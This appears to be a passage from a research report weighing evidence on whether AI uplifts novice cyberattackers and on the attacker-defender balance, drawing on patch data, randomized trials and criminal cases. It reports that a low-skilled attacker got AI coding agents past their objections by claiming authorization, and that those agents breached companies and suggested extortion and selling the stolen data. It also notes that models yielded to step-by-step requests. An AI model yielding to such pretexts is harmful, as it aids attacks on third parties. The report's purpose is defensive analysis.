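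Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly disclosed flaws in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records credit an AI system, but most records don't name any tool, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Disclosures by vendors and projects about their own software rose by a factor of 2.8, while those by third parties rose by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues think this suggests that the owners of code have gained the most so far.

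These owners have not become slower at fixing flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws found by researchers to software vendors, gives the vendors 120 days to release a patch. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median in the most recent quarter was 148 days, but that quarter included only 28 fixed cases. Google's Chrome browser team took 36 to 45 days to fix outside reports in 2026, about as long as in 2025. It took 16 to 26 days when the report credited AI.

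But these times cover only the flaws that someone fixed. Programs that sent large batches of reports to outside maintainers got 5% to 26% of them fixed, while those that sent fewer, carefully chosen reports got 58% to 94% fixed. For example, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers by November 2026, and the maintainers had fixed 165. They may fix more of the recent ones in time. Low fix rates also predate AI. One automated program tested the Linux kernel from 2019 to 2023, and 26% of its reports were fixed within 90 days.

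Many maintainers are volunteers, and they must also check reports that turn out to be wrong. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described real flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says the backlog forced curl to close its reporting program.

AI can also write patches, but this may help defenders less than it seems. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that most of the expense of a repair comes from checking that the patch doesn't break anything, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to upgrade. If AI clears the easy cases first, deep design flaws will make up more of the remaining backlog, and these are often the most valuable to attackers. Sistany offers this as an argument to test, because nobody has published a breakdown of repair costs that would settle it.

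### The race between attacks and patches

Once a flaw is public, attackers can study it, and often its patch, to work out an attack. Lbath and colleagues used a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to measure how quickly this happens. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of disclosure, the median time to listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. About a quarter of each year's entries were listed on or before the day of disclosure, and there was no trend in either figure.

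The security firm Mandiant instead measures the average time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues report that this fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning the attack came a week before the patch on average. Most of that fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Demonstrations suggest that AI could shorten the time further. In one, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, wrote working browser attacks from public patches within hours. Attackers don't yet seem to be doing this widely enough to affect the CISA figures.

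Organizations install patches much more slowly than that. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. According to Sistany, the share of flaws that organizations left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Attackers are known to use these flaws, so the delay is hard to excuse as sensible prioritization.

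Security teams' output appears to have grown, but more slowly than their workload. Sistany cites data from Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's report, showing that the number of cases of these flaws on its customers' systems grew 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The cases that teams closed still took a median of nine days. If Verizon's percentages apply to these totals, teams fully fixed about 137 million cases, roughly 22% more than the 112 million they fixed the year before.

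Verizon's report compares this to a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a post for Qualys (Abbasi, 2026). Qualys sells software for managing such flaws, so it benefits from the impression that defenders need help, but the pattern fits the fourth condition. AI-assisted attackers probably did not cause it, because Verizon's data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws, according to Help Net Security. Many organizations were already falling behind, and large numbers of newly capable novices would add to their backlog.

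### The case that defenders gain more

The best evidence that AI can help defenders comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

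Much of that fall occurred because the firms disclosed many more flaws while the number that attackers exploited did not change. The study suggests that publishing thousands of additional flaws gave attackers no extra help, which had been a serious worry, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Mosk acknowledges that the firms were not chosen at random and that the data do not show whether users installed the patches.

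Glasswing also gave defenders a better tool than most attackers had. This is the case in the last column of the zero-day table, where only the defender makes more effort and the attacker always loses. Glasswing therefore can't show what happens when both sides have the same model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested something closer to that by having AI agents attack and defend in live hacking competitions. When defenders had to keep their systems running as well as secure, the difference between the two sides' success rates was not statistically significant. That suggests attackers don't automatically win, although the competitions didn't include real-world difficulties such as old hospital equipment and overworked administrators.

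*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) argues mathematically that defenders can withstand huge numbers of attackers. It models a target with several layers of defense, all of which an attacker must get through. If each layer fails 43% of the time, ten layers keep the chance of any breach from five independent attacks at about 0.1%. Keeping it that low against a million attacks takes only about 25 layers. Each new layer cuts every attack's chance of success by more than half, so the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attacks.

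Lohn then considers attackers who learn from each failure. Suppose 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and every attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. The chance that even one attacker gets through is less than 5%, and doubling the number of layers reduces it to about 2 in 100 million. The calculation assumes that no single mistake defeats several layers at once, which is optimistic for defenders, but it also leaves out a benefit to them, since repairing the damage from one attack often stops other attackers.

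### The case that defenders gain later and unevenly

Lohn's result depends on defenders having all 15 layers. With only 10, and everything else the same, each attacker's chance of success is still only about 0.006%. But with 100,000 attackers, about six would get through on average, and the chance of at least one breach would be over 99%. A few missing defenses can therefore matter as much as a very large increase in the number of attackers.

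Many organizations lack even basic defenses. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

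This neglect may have been rational when skilled attackers were too few to bother with most small firms. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win because they keep investing, so that reassuring result might never apply to small firms that don't invest.

Unequal access to AI adds to the problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that countries whose adversaries have the best models may be unable to get equivalent tools for their own defenders, because of price, infrastructure or another country's export controls. Project Glasswing excluded Chinese and Russian firms from the start. Other firms got some indirect help. Outside researchers who had worked only on the participants' software found fewer flaws there and turned to other companies' products, and Mosk found that they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in those products as before.

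Early access also doesn't last long. Lbath and colleagues note that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, came out four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. A large software company can search much of its code in four months, but a hospital that takes longer than that to approve a new security tool would face attackers with a comparable model before its own defenders had one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check that AI tools are reliable enough to use, while attackers can just try them.

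So far, the fourth condition seems to hold for many organizations that use software, but not for the large companies that write it. If novices break the balance, they will probably break it first for small firms, local governments and hospitals. National figures might not show this for some time, because a clinic that takes weeks to recover from an attack adds very little to a country's total losses.

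## Whether AI makes novices capable attackers

The first of the four conditions is that AI lets novices carry out attacks they could not before. Until early 2026 the evidence for this was weak. Novices with a chatbot got a little further in hacking exercises than novices without one, but they rarely completed a difficult attack. AI agents have since completed the same exercises with very little human help, and security researchers have found at least one low-skilled criminal using such agents against real companies.

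Most of the experiments use "capture the flag" challenges. Participants try to break into a practice system with known weaknesses and find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that they succeeded. These challenges are legal, repeatable and easy to score. But usually nobody is defending the system, so the challenges test whether a person can break in, not whether a security team would have noticed.

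### What novices gained from chatbots

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early study of this kind, which Meta ran with 62 volunteers from its own staff. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on one challenge with ordinary search engines, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time.

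The challenges had four phases, from reconnaissance to gaining fuller control of the target. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance. No novice finished every phase of either challenge, and the phases they completed faster would not have taken them much longer without the model.

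These figures are hard to interpret. Everyone worked the first hour without the model and the second with it, so they may have done better the second time because they had practiced. Some volunteers may also have rushed the second hour because it ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have a complete record. Practice would make the model look more helpful than it was, while the other two problems would hide some of its help. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only a large effect.

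*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, gave novices easier tasks and measured their progress in smaller steps. The eight tasks were ones that a "script kiddie", slang for an unskilled attacker who runs programs other people wrote, might realistically attempt. The 38 novices made 101 attempts, working either with code written by AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet.

People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, a statistically significant gain (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen attempt with the code got further than one without it, where 50% would mean no benefit, and the interval ran from 46% to 72%. That uncertainty is unsurprising with only about 13 attempts per task.

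The weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time even without help. Still, the result fits the general pattern in Meta's study, where the model seemed to help novices more than experts.

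### The RAND trial

The largest randomized trial of novices so far took place at RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned it. Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people, from novices to technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity. Only half could use AI, and their models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

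The participants faced three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack. Together the chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe these results as limited evidence because the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

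A trial of this size could miss a large effect on novices. An illustrative calculation assumes that half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that around half of them completed the easiest chain. An observed gain of 18 percentage points would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 40 points, which includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to be alarming.

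Under the same assumptions, if AI really raised novices' completion rate by 18 points, a trial like this would produce a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 120 novices in each group. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Their gains differed by 13 points, with an interval that would run from about −18 to 44. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI failed to help novices, or that it helped them more than it helped technical participants.

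On the harder chains, by contrast, nearly everyone fails, so a trial can rule out a large effect but not a small one. Small effects matter when there are many attackers. If AI raised the share of novices who could complete a hard attack from 0.1% to 1%, a group of 78 novices with AI would average less than one success. Among a million would-be attackers, the same change would mean 10,000 capable people instead of 1,000.

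Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. As in the earlier five-step example, help with the easy steps may produce few extra successes while a hard step remains. But it could lead more people to try, and it would help much more if another tool removed the hard step.

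Refusals reduced the help that participants got. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half (roughly 16 of the 78 people with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what novices could get from commercial products with safeguards in place. That is the right measure for people who use those products as sold, but it probably understates what someone could get from an equally capable model without safeguards.

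Safeguards at the time were also easier to avoid than these figures suggest. Che and colleagues tested ten models separately from their human participants. The models rarely refused requests made one small step at a time, even when they recognized the safety concern in another test.

### Agents instead of chatbots

A chatbot can suggest a command, but the novice has to run it, understand the error message and decide what to try next. An agent does these things itself. The difference matters most for novices, because they are least able to recover when the first suggestion doesn't work.

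In a 72-hour competition on the training platform Hack The Box, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of AI agents with human supervisors attempted at least one of 36 challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of teams. The best human team beat the best AI team, and three of the challenges were not solved by any AI team.

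This evidence that agents help weaker hackers most is less strong than it looks, because teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. People who can set up an AI agent for a hacking competition may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. Some of the human-only teams may have registered out of curiosity and given up after an hour. A low-ranked team also isn't necessarily a team of novices.

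RAND's own follow-up is more informative because it used the same challenges as the randomized trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave those challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the human operators intervened only to get around processes that had stopped responding.

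| | Randomized trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Form of AI | Chatbot that advised a person | Agent that carried out the attack |
| Human role | 157 participants attempted the challenges, half of them without AI | Researchers gave simple prompts and restarted stuck processes |
| Time | Eight hours | Less than an hour per challenge |
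| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved all of them |
| Defenders | None | None |

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges without cyber expertise. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign new novices to work with or without the agent. Their result shows what the agent can do with simple instructions from researchers who knew that the challenges had solutions and could presumably tell a stuck process from a slow one. A beginner might give up early or fail to notice that the agent was doing something useless.

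The model and the form of AI (chatbot or agent) also changed at the same time, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. A newer model might have made the chatbot much more useful, or the older models might have done far better as agents. At least one run was also easier than a fresh attempt would have been, because the model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

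Even so, the change looks substantial. A control group matters most when people might have succeeded anyway, but the first trial had already shown that almost nobody could complete the harder challenges in eight hours, even with a chatbot. The cost is also less than a fiftieth of the budget limit for an OC1 operation.

It is still uncertain how often real novices would get the same results. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of novices who used an agent framework to learn capture-the-flag hacking, but it lacks the controlled comparison needed to estimate uplift. A trial that gave some novices a current chatbot, others a current agent and the rest neither would resolve much of this uncertainty.

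### Three low-skilled offenders

Criminal cases can partly fill this gap because they involve real offenders and real targets. But nobody can observe what the same person would have achieved without AI, so investigators have to infer it from the questions the person asked and the mistakes they made.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a seller in the UK who had used Claude to develop ransomware and had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Packages cost between $400 and $1,200. The seller apparently could not write the encryption, the features that hid the software from security tools, or the code that worked with Windows internals. Claude supplied all three and helped fix problems.

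Anthropic banned the account and names no victims of the software. The case therefore shows that someone with little technical skill could produce a marketable criminal product, but not that buyers used it successfully. Anthropic also judged the seller's skill by their dependence on Claude, but a competent programmer in a hurry might ask for much of the same help. The uplift to buyers is even less clear, since they could already get ransomware from other sellers.

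**The firewall campaign.** AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the second offender, a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. A firewall controls traffic between an organization's network and the internet. The attackers got in through control pages that anyone on the internet could reach, which had weak passwords and no second login step. They did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

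The attackers could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks on their own. AWS rates their skill as low to medium, so they may not have been complete novices. They used at least two commercial AI services to write attack plans, scripts and custom tools, and AWS estimates that attacks on this scale would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. In several organizations they stole the complete database of login credentials and tried to reach backup systems. Criminals often do this before they deploy ransomware, but AWS doesn't report that these attackers deployed any.

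Their attacks mostly failed when they needed anything beyond the simplest automated methods. They wrote in their notes that targets had installed patches, closed the connections the attack needed or used software versions it didn't work on. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attackers couldn't adapt when a real network differed from the plan, and they usually moved on to an easier victim. They also left their plans and their victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's investigators found the files.

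An agent might have solved some of these problems, because it can read an error message and try something else, which these attackers could not do. But it could not have logged in with a password that the owner had changed or exploited a flaw that the owner had fixed.

A case from June 2026 is the closest test of RAND's conclusion outside the laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), researchers at the security group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which a man had directed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. He had installed the agents on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner found them and passed on the records. The records included his instructions, so the researchers could see how little he contributed.

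He often gave only a vague order and left the rest to Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected data. The agents sometimes objected, but he could usually get past their objections by claiming the work was authorized. The researchers concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that he appeared to lack. The records documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

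The records don't confirm that he made any money from them. The agents objected mostly when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, because this didn't fit his story about authorized testing. They eventually suggested several options, including extortion and selling the data. The agent could make up for his ignorance of hacking, but it didn't stop him from identifying himself. He asked Claude to improve his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education, and he later revealed his home internet address.

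These offenders are not typical. Amazon's investigators and OALABS learned so much about them because they were careless, and attackers who hide better are less likely to appear in a published case. But companies and researchers also have little reason to write about the many beginners who ask an AI system for help, fail and give up. The cases prove that some low-skilled people can now breach real organizations, but they provide almost no evidence of what fraction can.

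### How far their skills now reach

Anthropic draws a broader conclusion in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In a section titled "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", it argues that AI has removed the gap in labor and tools that used to separate state-sponsored operations from individuals. Its examples include a politically motivated hacker with stolen access to AI services and several financially motivated individuals, each of whom kept up a campaign against multiple victims.

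But a lone attacker is not necessarily a novice. Two of the cases Anthropic describes in most detail involve a suspected Russian espionage operation and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts. Anthropic calls some of the opportunistic criminals it investigated "advanced threat actors". AI may have let each of them do the work of a team, which is serious, but that is different from giving a beginner the abilities of an expert. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse.

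Anthropic's analysis of a larger group gives a better idea of what less skilled people attempt. It covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors*. The least skilled users tried about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Two thirds of the accounts used AI to write malware, but only 7% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

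The small difference between 16 and 20 suggests that AI lets beginners attempt most of what experts attempt. It doesn't show that they succeed as often, because asking for help with a technique counts whether or not the attack works. Anthropic also included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, which may have left out beginners who tried one thing and stopped.

Novices using AI agents can probably now break into unmonitored systems with known, unpatched weaknesses. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", and the breaches at the 14 companies suggest that some already can. The firewall campaign supports a narrower claim, because low-skilled attackers could guess weak passwords long before AI. There, AI probably mainly increased the number of victims and what the attackers could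 do once inside.

The evidence doesn't cover hardened targets. Neither RAND study included defenders who could detect an intruder and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests should. The AI Security Institute concluded that its own tests of AI agents don't show how agents would perform against defended company networks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. None of these studies or the three cases shows a novice using AI to find a zero-day in widely used software and then attacking a well-protected organization with it.

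This limit may not last. The human trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and the follow-up used models current in April 2026. Stronger ones have appeared since, including open-weight models whose users can remove the safeguards. Novices can also get better results by paying for more computation. The Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that giving agents ten times as much computation improved their performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running them.

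So the first condition seems to hold for poorly defended organizations, though nobody has measured how many novices could carry out such attacks. It remains unproven for well-defended ones. Novices still have many targets, because many organizations are slow to install patches.

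## Whether more capable novices would mean more damage

More capable novices would break the attacker-defender balance only if lack of skill is what now limits successful attacks and the additional attacks would add up to severe damage. A novice who can break into a company will not necessarily try, and may not gain anything by it. Skill doesn't seem to be the main limit on crime for profit, where finding worthwhile victims and getting paid are often harder than breaking in. Skill matters more for people who only want to cause disruption. Cybercrime already costs so much that even a small percentage increase would be expensive.

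### Why most possible attacks never happen

Billions of people use the internet, many of them with weak passwords and old software, yet most get through a typical year unharmed. Florêncio and Herley try to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker targeting one particular person needs to find only one weakness, but someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on the average attempt. In their example, some people use their dog's name as their bank password. Knowing the name would occasionally get an attacker into an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

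Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the rule that an attack's average gain must exceed its cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Herley considers cost the main limit on attackers. If attacks were really free, he argues, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

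Some attacks, such as mass phishing, cost little more to send to two million people than to one million. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attacks requiring effort for each victim are profitable only if the attacker can pick out victims who are worth much more than average. Since wealth is very unevenly distributed, almost no one is worth attacking this way.

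Profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among other people. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it, according to figures Herley cites, even though doctors have had decades to improve the test.

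Newcomers also compete with existing criminals. *Small World*, a mathematical study of attackers who share a pool of potential victims, finds that several attackers always extract less in total than one attacker would alone. The losses from pursuing the same victims grow as good victims become rarer. For example, if two gangs email the same 10,000 people and can rob each victim only once, together they take the same amount as one gang would but spend twice as much.

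The upfront work of exploiting a new flaw also discourages attackers from using many different ones. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict that mass attackers will usually exploit one flaw per version of a program, prefer easy flaws, and adopt new ones slowly. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. Many flaws therefore go unused even though some attackers have the skill to exploit them.

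### How cheaper attempts change the calculation

AI could reverse this conclusion by making each attempt cheaper. In a simple model,

average profit per attempt = chance of success × (amount stolen − cost of cashing out) − cost per attempt

The figures below are invented.

| | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Stolen per success | Cost of cashing out | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
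| Without AI | $50 | 1% | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$20 |
| AI makes attempts cheaper | $10 | 1% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Cheaper attempts, many competitors | $10 | 0.3% | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$1 |
| Cheaper attempts, scarce money launderers | $10 | 1% | $5,000 | $4,500 | −$5 |

Without AI, a sensible criminal makes no attempts, although 1% would succeed. With AI, attackers are no better at breaking in and the success rate is still 1%, but 100,000 attempts would take $5 million from about 1,000 victims and leave the attackers with a $2 million profit.

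The change is also abrupt. Attempts become profitable only when they cost less than $30, so a fall from $31 to $29 could start a crime wave even if an earlier fall from $50 to $31 made no difference. In the real world, different kinds of attack have different break-even points, so the total would rise more smoothly. Still, the fact that a certain attack doesn't happen today is weak evidence that it won't happen as AI gets cheaper.

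Competition eventually limits attackers' profits. In this example, new attackers would keep arriving until they had exploited or alerted enough potential victims to lower the chance of success to about 0.33%. But competition reduces the harm to victims less than it reduces attackers' profits. A company still has to pay investigators and replace equipment after an attack that earns the attacker nothing, and beginners may keep attacking at a loss because they overestimate their chances.

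Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims. If the cost in Herley's example fell by a factor of ten, the attacker would need one success in 200 attempts instead of one in 20. The telltale sign would then only have to be 50 times more common among profitable victims than among others. Such a sign is still difficult to find, but AI might also be better at spotting one.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models could make it profitable to tailor attacks to individual victims on a large scale. They tested part of this idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional search tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct.

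The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, so an attacker who has someone's email can now learn personal details, such as their dog's name, for little money. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive for widespread use, but they expected prices to keep falling.

They make a similar argument about unpopular software. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left programs with few users alone. AI could find simple flaws in thousands of them. Mistakes would matter little, since an attacker whose AI wastes 10% of its attempts loses only about 10% of the income.

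Carlini and colleagues give the best reply to Florêncio and Herley, but they assume a technically capable crime group with moderate resources, so their argument isn't mainly about novices.

### Getting paid and not getting caught

A stolen bank password is worth much less than the balance of the account. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so thieves use "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley therefore thinks thieves are limited by how many mules they can recruit, rather than how many passwords they can steal. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its operators just $2.7 million.

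AI can write convincing messages to potential money mules, but a real person still has to accept the transfer. Making money was also a problem for the man who used AI agents to breach at least 14 companies. He had to ask the agents how to profit from the stolen data.

Most people with the skills to commit cybercrime don't want to. Many of the world's millions of software developers could learn to attack a poorly defended company, but very few do. Some have moral objections, some are afraid of prison, and many have better-paid work. An AI agent doesn't remove moral objections. It might make arrest seem less likely to someone working alone at home, but commercial AI services keep records that can help investigators.

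AI could weaken the third reason. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) say in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that demand for workers in the legitimate technology industry has tended to draw talent away from crime. In 2026, however, users of criminal forums complained that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. If AI reduces honest programmers' incomes, a few may turn to crime, though nobody has shown that this is happening.

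People who attack for political reasons or for fun don't need to get paid, so someone who wants to deface a website or publish stolen records has succeeded once they get in. DeXpose's *Cybercrime Statistics 2026 (Updated)* cites a European collection of 4,875 incidents from the year to June 2025. About 77% were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working, and politically motivated hackers carried out many of these. The collection is incomplete and denial-of-service attacks are easy to notice, so their true share is probably lower.

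These attackers already have the motive and mostly use a technique that takes very little skill. AI agents could let them destroy data or disable equipment instead, so they are the group most plausibly limited by lack of skill.

### What offenders do with AI

The best evidence on ordinary cybercriminals comes from the study by Hughes and colleagues, who used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of underground forum posts. They gathered 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, closely analyzed about 3,200 of them, and later added data up to July 10, 2026.

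The researchers found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made attack programs already met their needs. Skilled users, who knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes, gained more, mainly by saving time on routine programming. Users sometimes bragged about AI-written attack tools, but more experienced members often mocked the results. They found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw.

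"Dark AI" products, chatbots advertised as free of safeguards, were also disappointing. People who claimed to run one of the best-known services admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that well-known tricks could get the same results from ChatGPT. After late 2024, forum users had more trouble finding such tricks, and the ones they found often stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards slow novices down.

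AI had its clearest effects on spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. These businesses make very little from each page or victim, so they benefit from producing more text. Even they had problems with competition, and some scammers returned to personal conversations because potential victims had become suspicious of automated ones.

Hughes and colleagues divide the growth of new types of cybercrime into six stages. The conditions for the crime must first exist, and offenders must overcome barriers such as lack of skill. They then need to find ways to expand and get past bottlenecks. Growth also depends on defenders being absent or ineffective, and competition for victims or resources eventually stops it. Even if AI removed the skill barrier completely, a criminal could still get stuck at a later stage.

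Claude became widely popular on the forums from January 2026, but the pattern changed less than one might expect. Beginners complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Some took low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

This supports the economic objection, but forums are an incomplete record. People who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet, and organized crime groups and states may not discuss their work there. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers of criminal tools would advertise any real success. That is a fair point about products, but it is less convincing for someone who works alone with a commercial agent and has nothing to sell, since the man who breached the 14 companies did not need a forum or a seller.

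### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and the user's way of accessing it could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

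The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year studied to 56.1% in the second. Account holders also used AI more often for work inside a victim's network, such as finding out which user accounts existed, and less often for phishing. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that their activities are becoming riskier.

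The rising percentage can't show that the number of dangerous attackers has grown, because it covers only people Anthropic caught. The invented figures below show how the percentage could rise by the same amount even if the population of attackers didn't change.

| | Higher-risk attackers | Lower-risk attackers | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone using the service, both halves | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
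| Caught in the first half | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Caught in the second half | 300 | 240 | 56% |

Here the company catches 3% of the lower-risk attackers in both halves. It catches 6% of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and 15% in the second, perhaps because it has learned to recognize them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the real increase. They also chose accounts with enough evidence to analyze in detail, so better records of serious cases could have had the same effect.

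A company's users can also change while the total number of attackers stays the same. If a competitor tightened its safeguards, some of the most skilled criminals using its models might move to Claude. Anthropic also can't see people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The score could rise without any change in behavior, because it partly measures what the model can do, and models improved during the year.

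The increase may still be real. Guru and colleagues report that low- and medium-skilled users increasingly sought help with live operations, which is consistent with the criminal cases from 2026. But a company's count of the people it has caught doesn't show how many escaped detection or how much victims lost.

### Earlier tools that made attacks easier

Even before AI, technology let people carry out attacks they didn't understand. Cybercrime has become a service industry since the 2000s, as Hughes and colleagues describe. Tool makers found they could earn more by renting out their tools with customer support than by selling them to people who struggled to use them. The realistic baseline for a novice without AI is therefore what they could do with rented tools.

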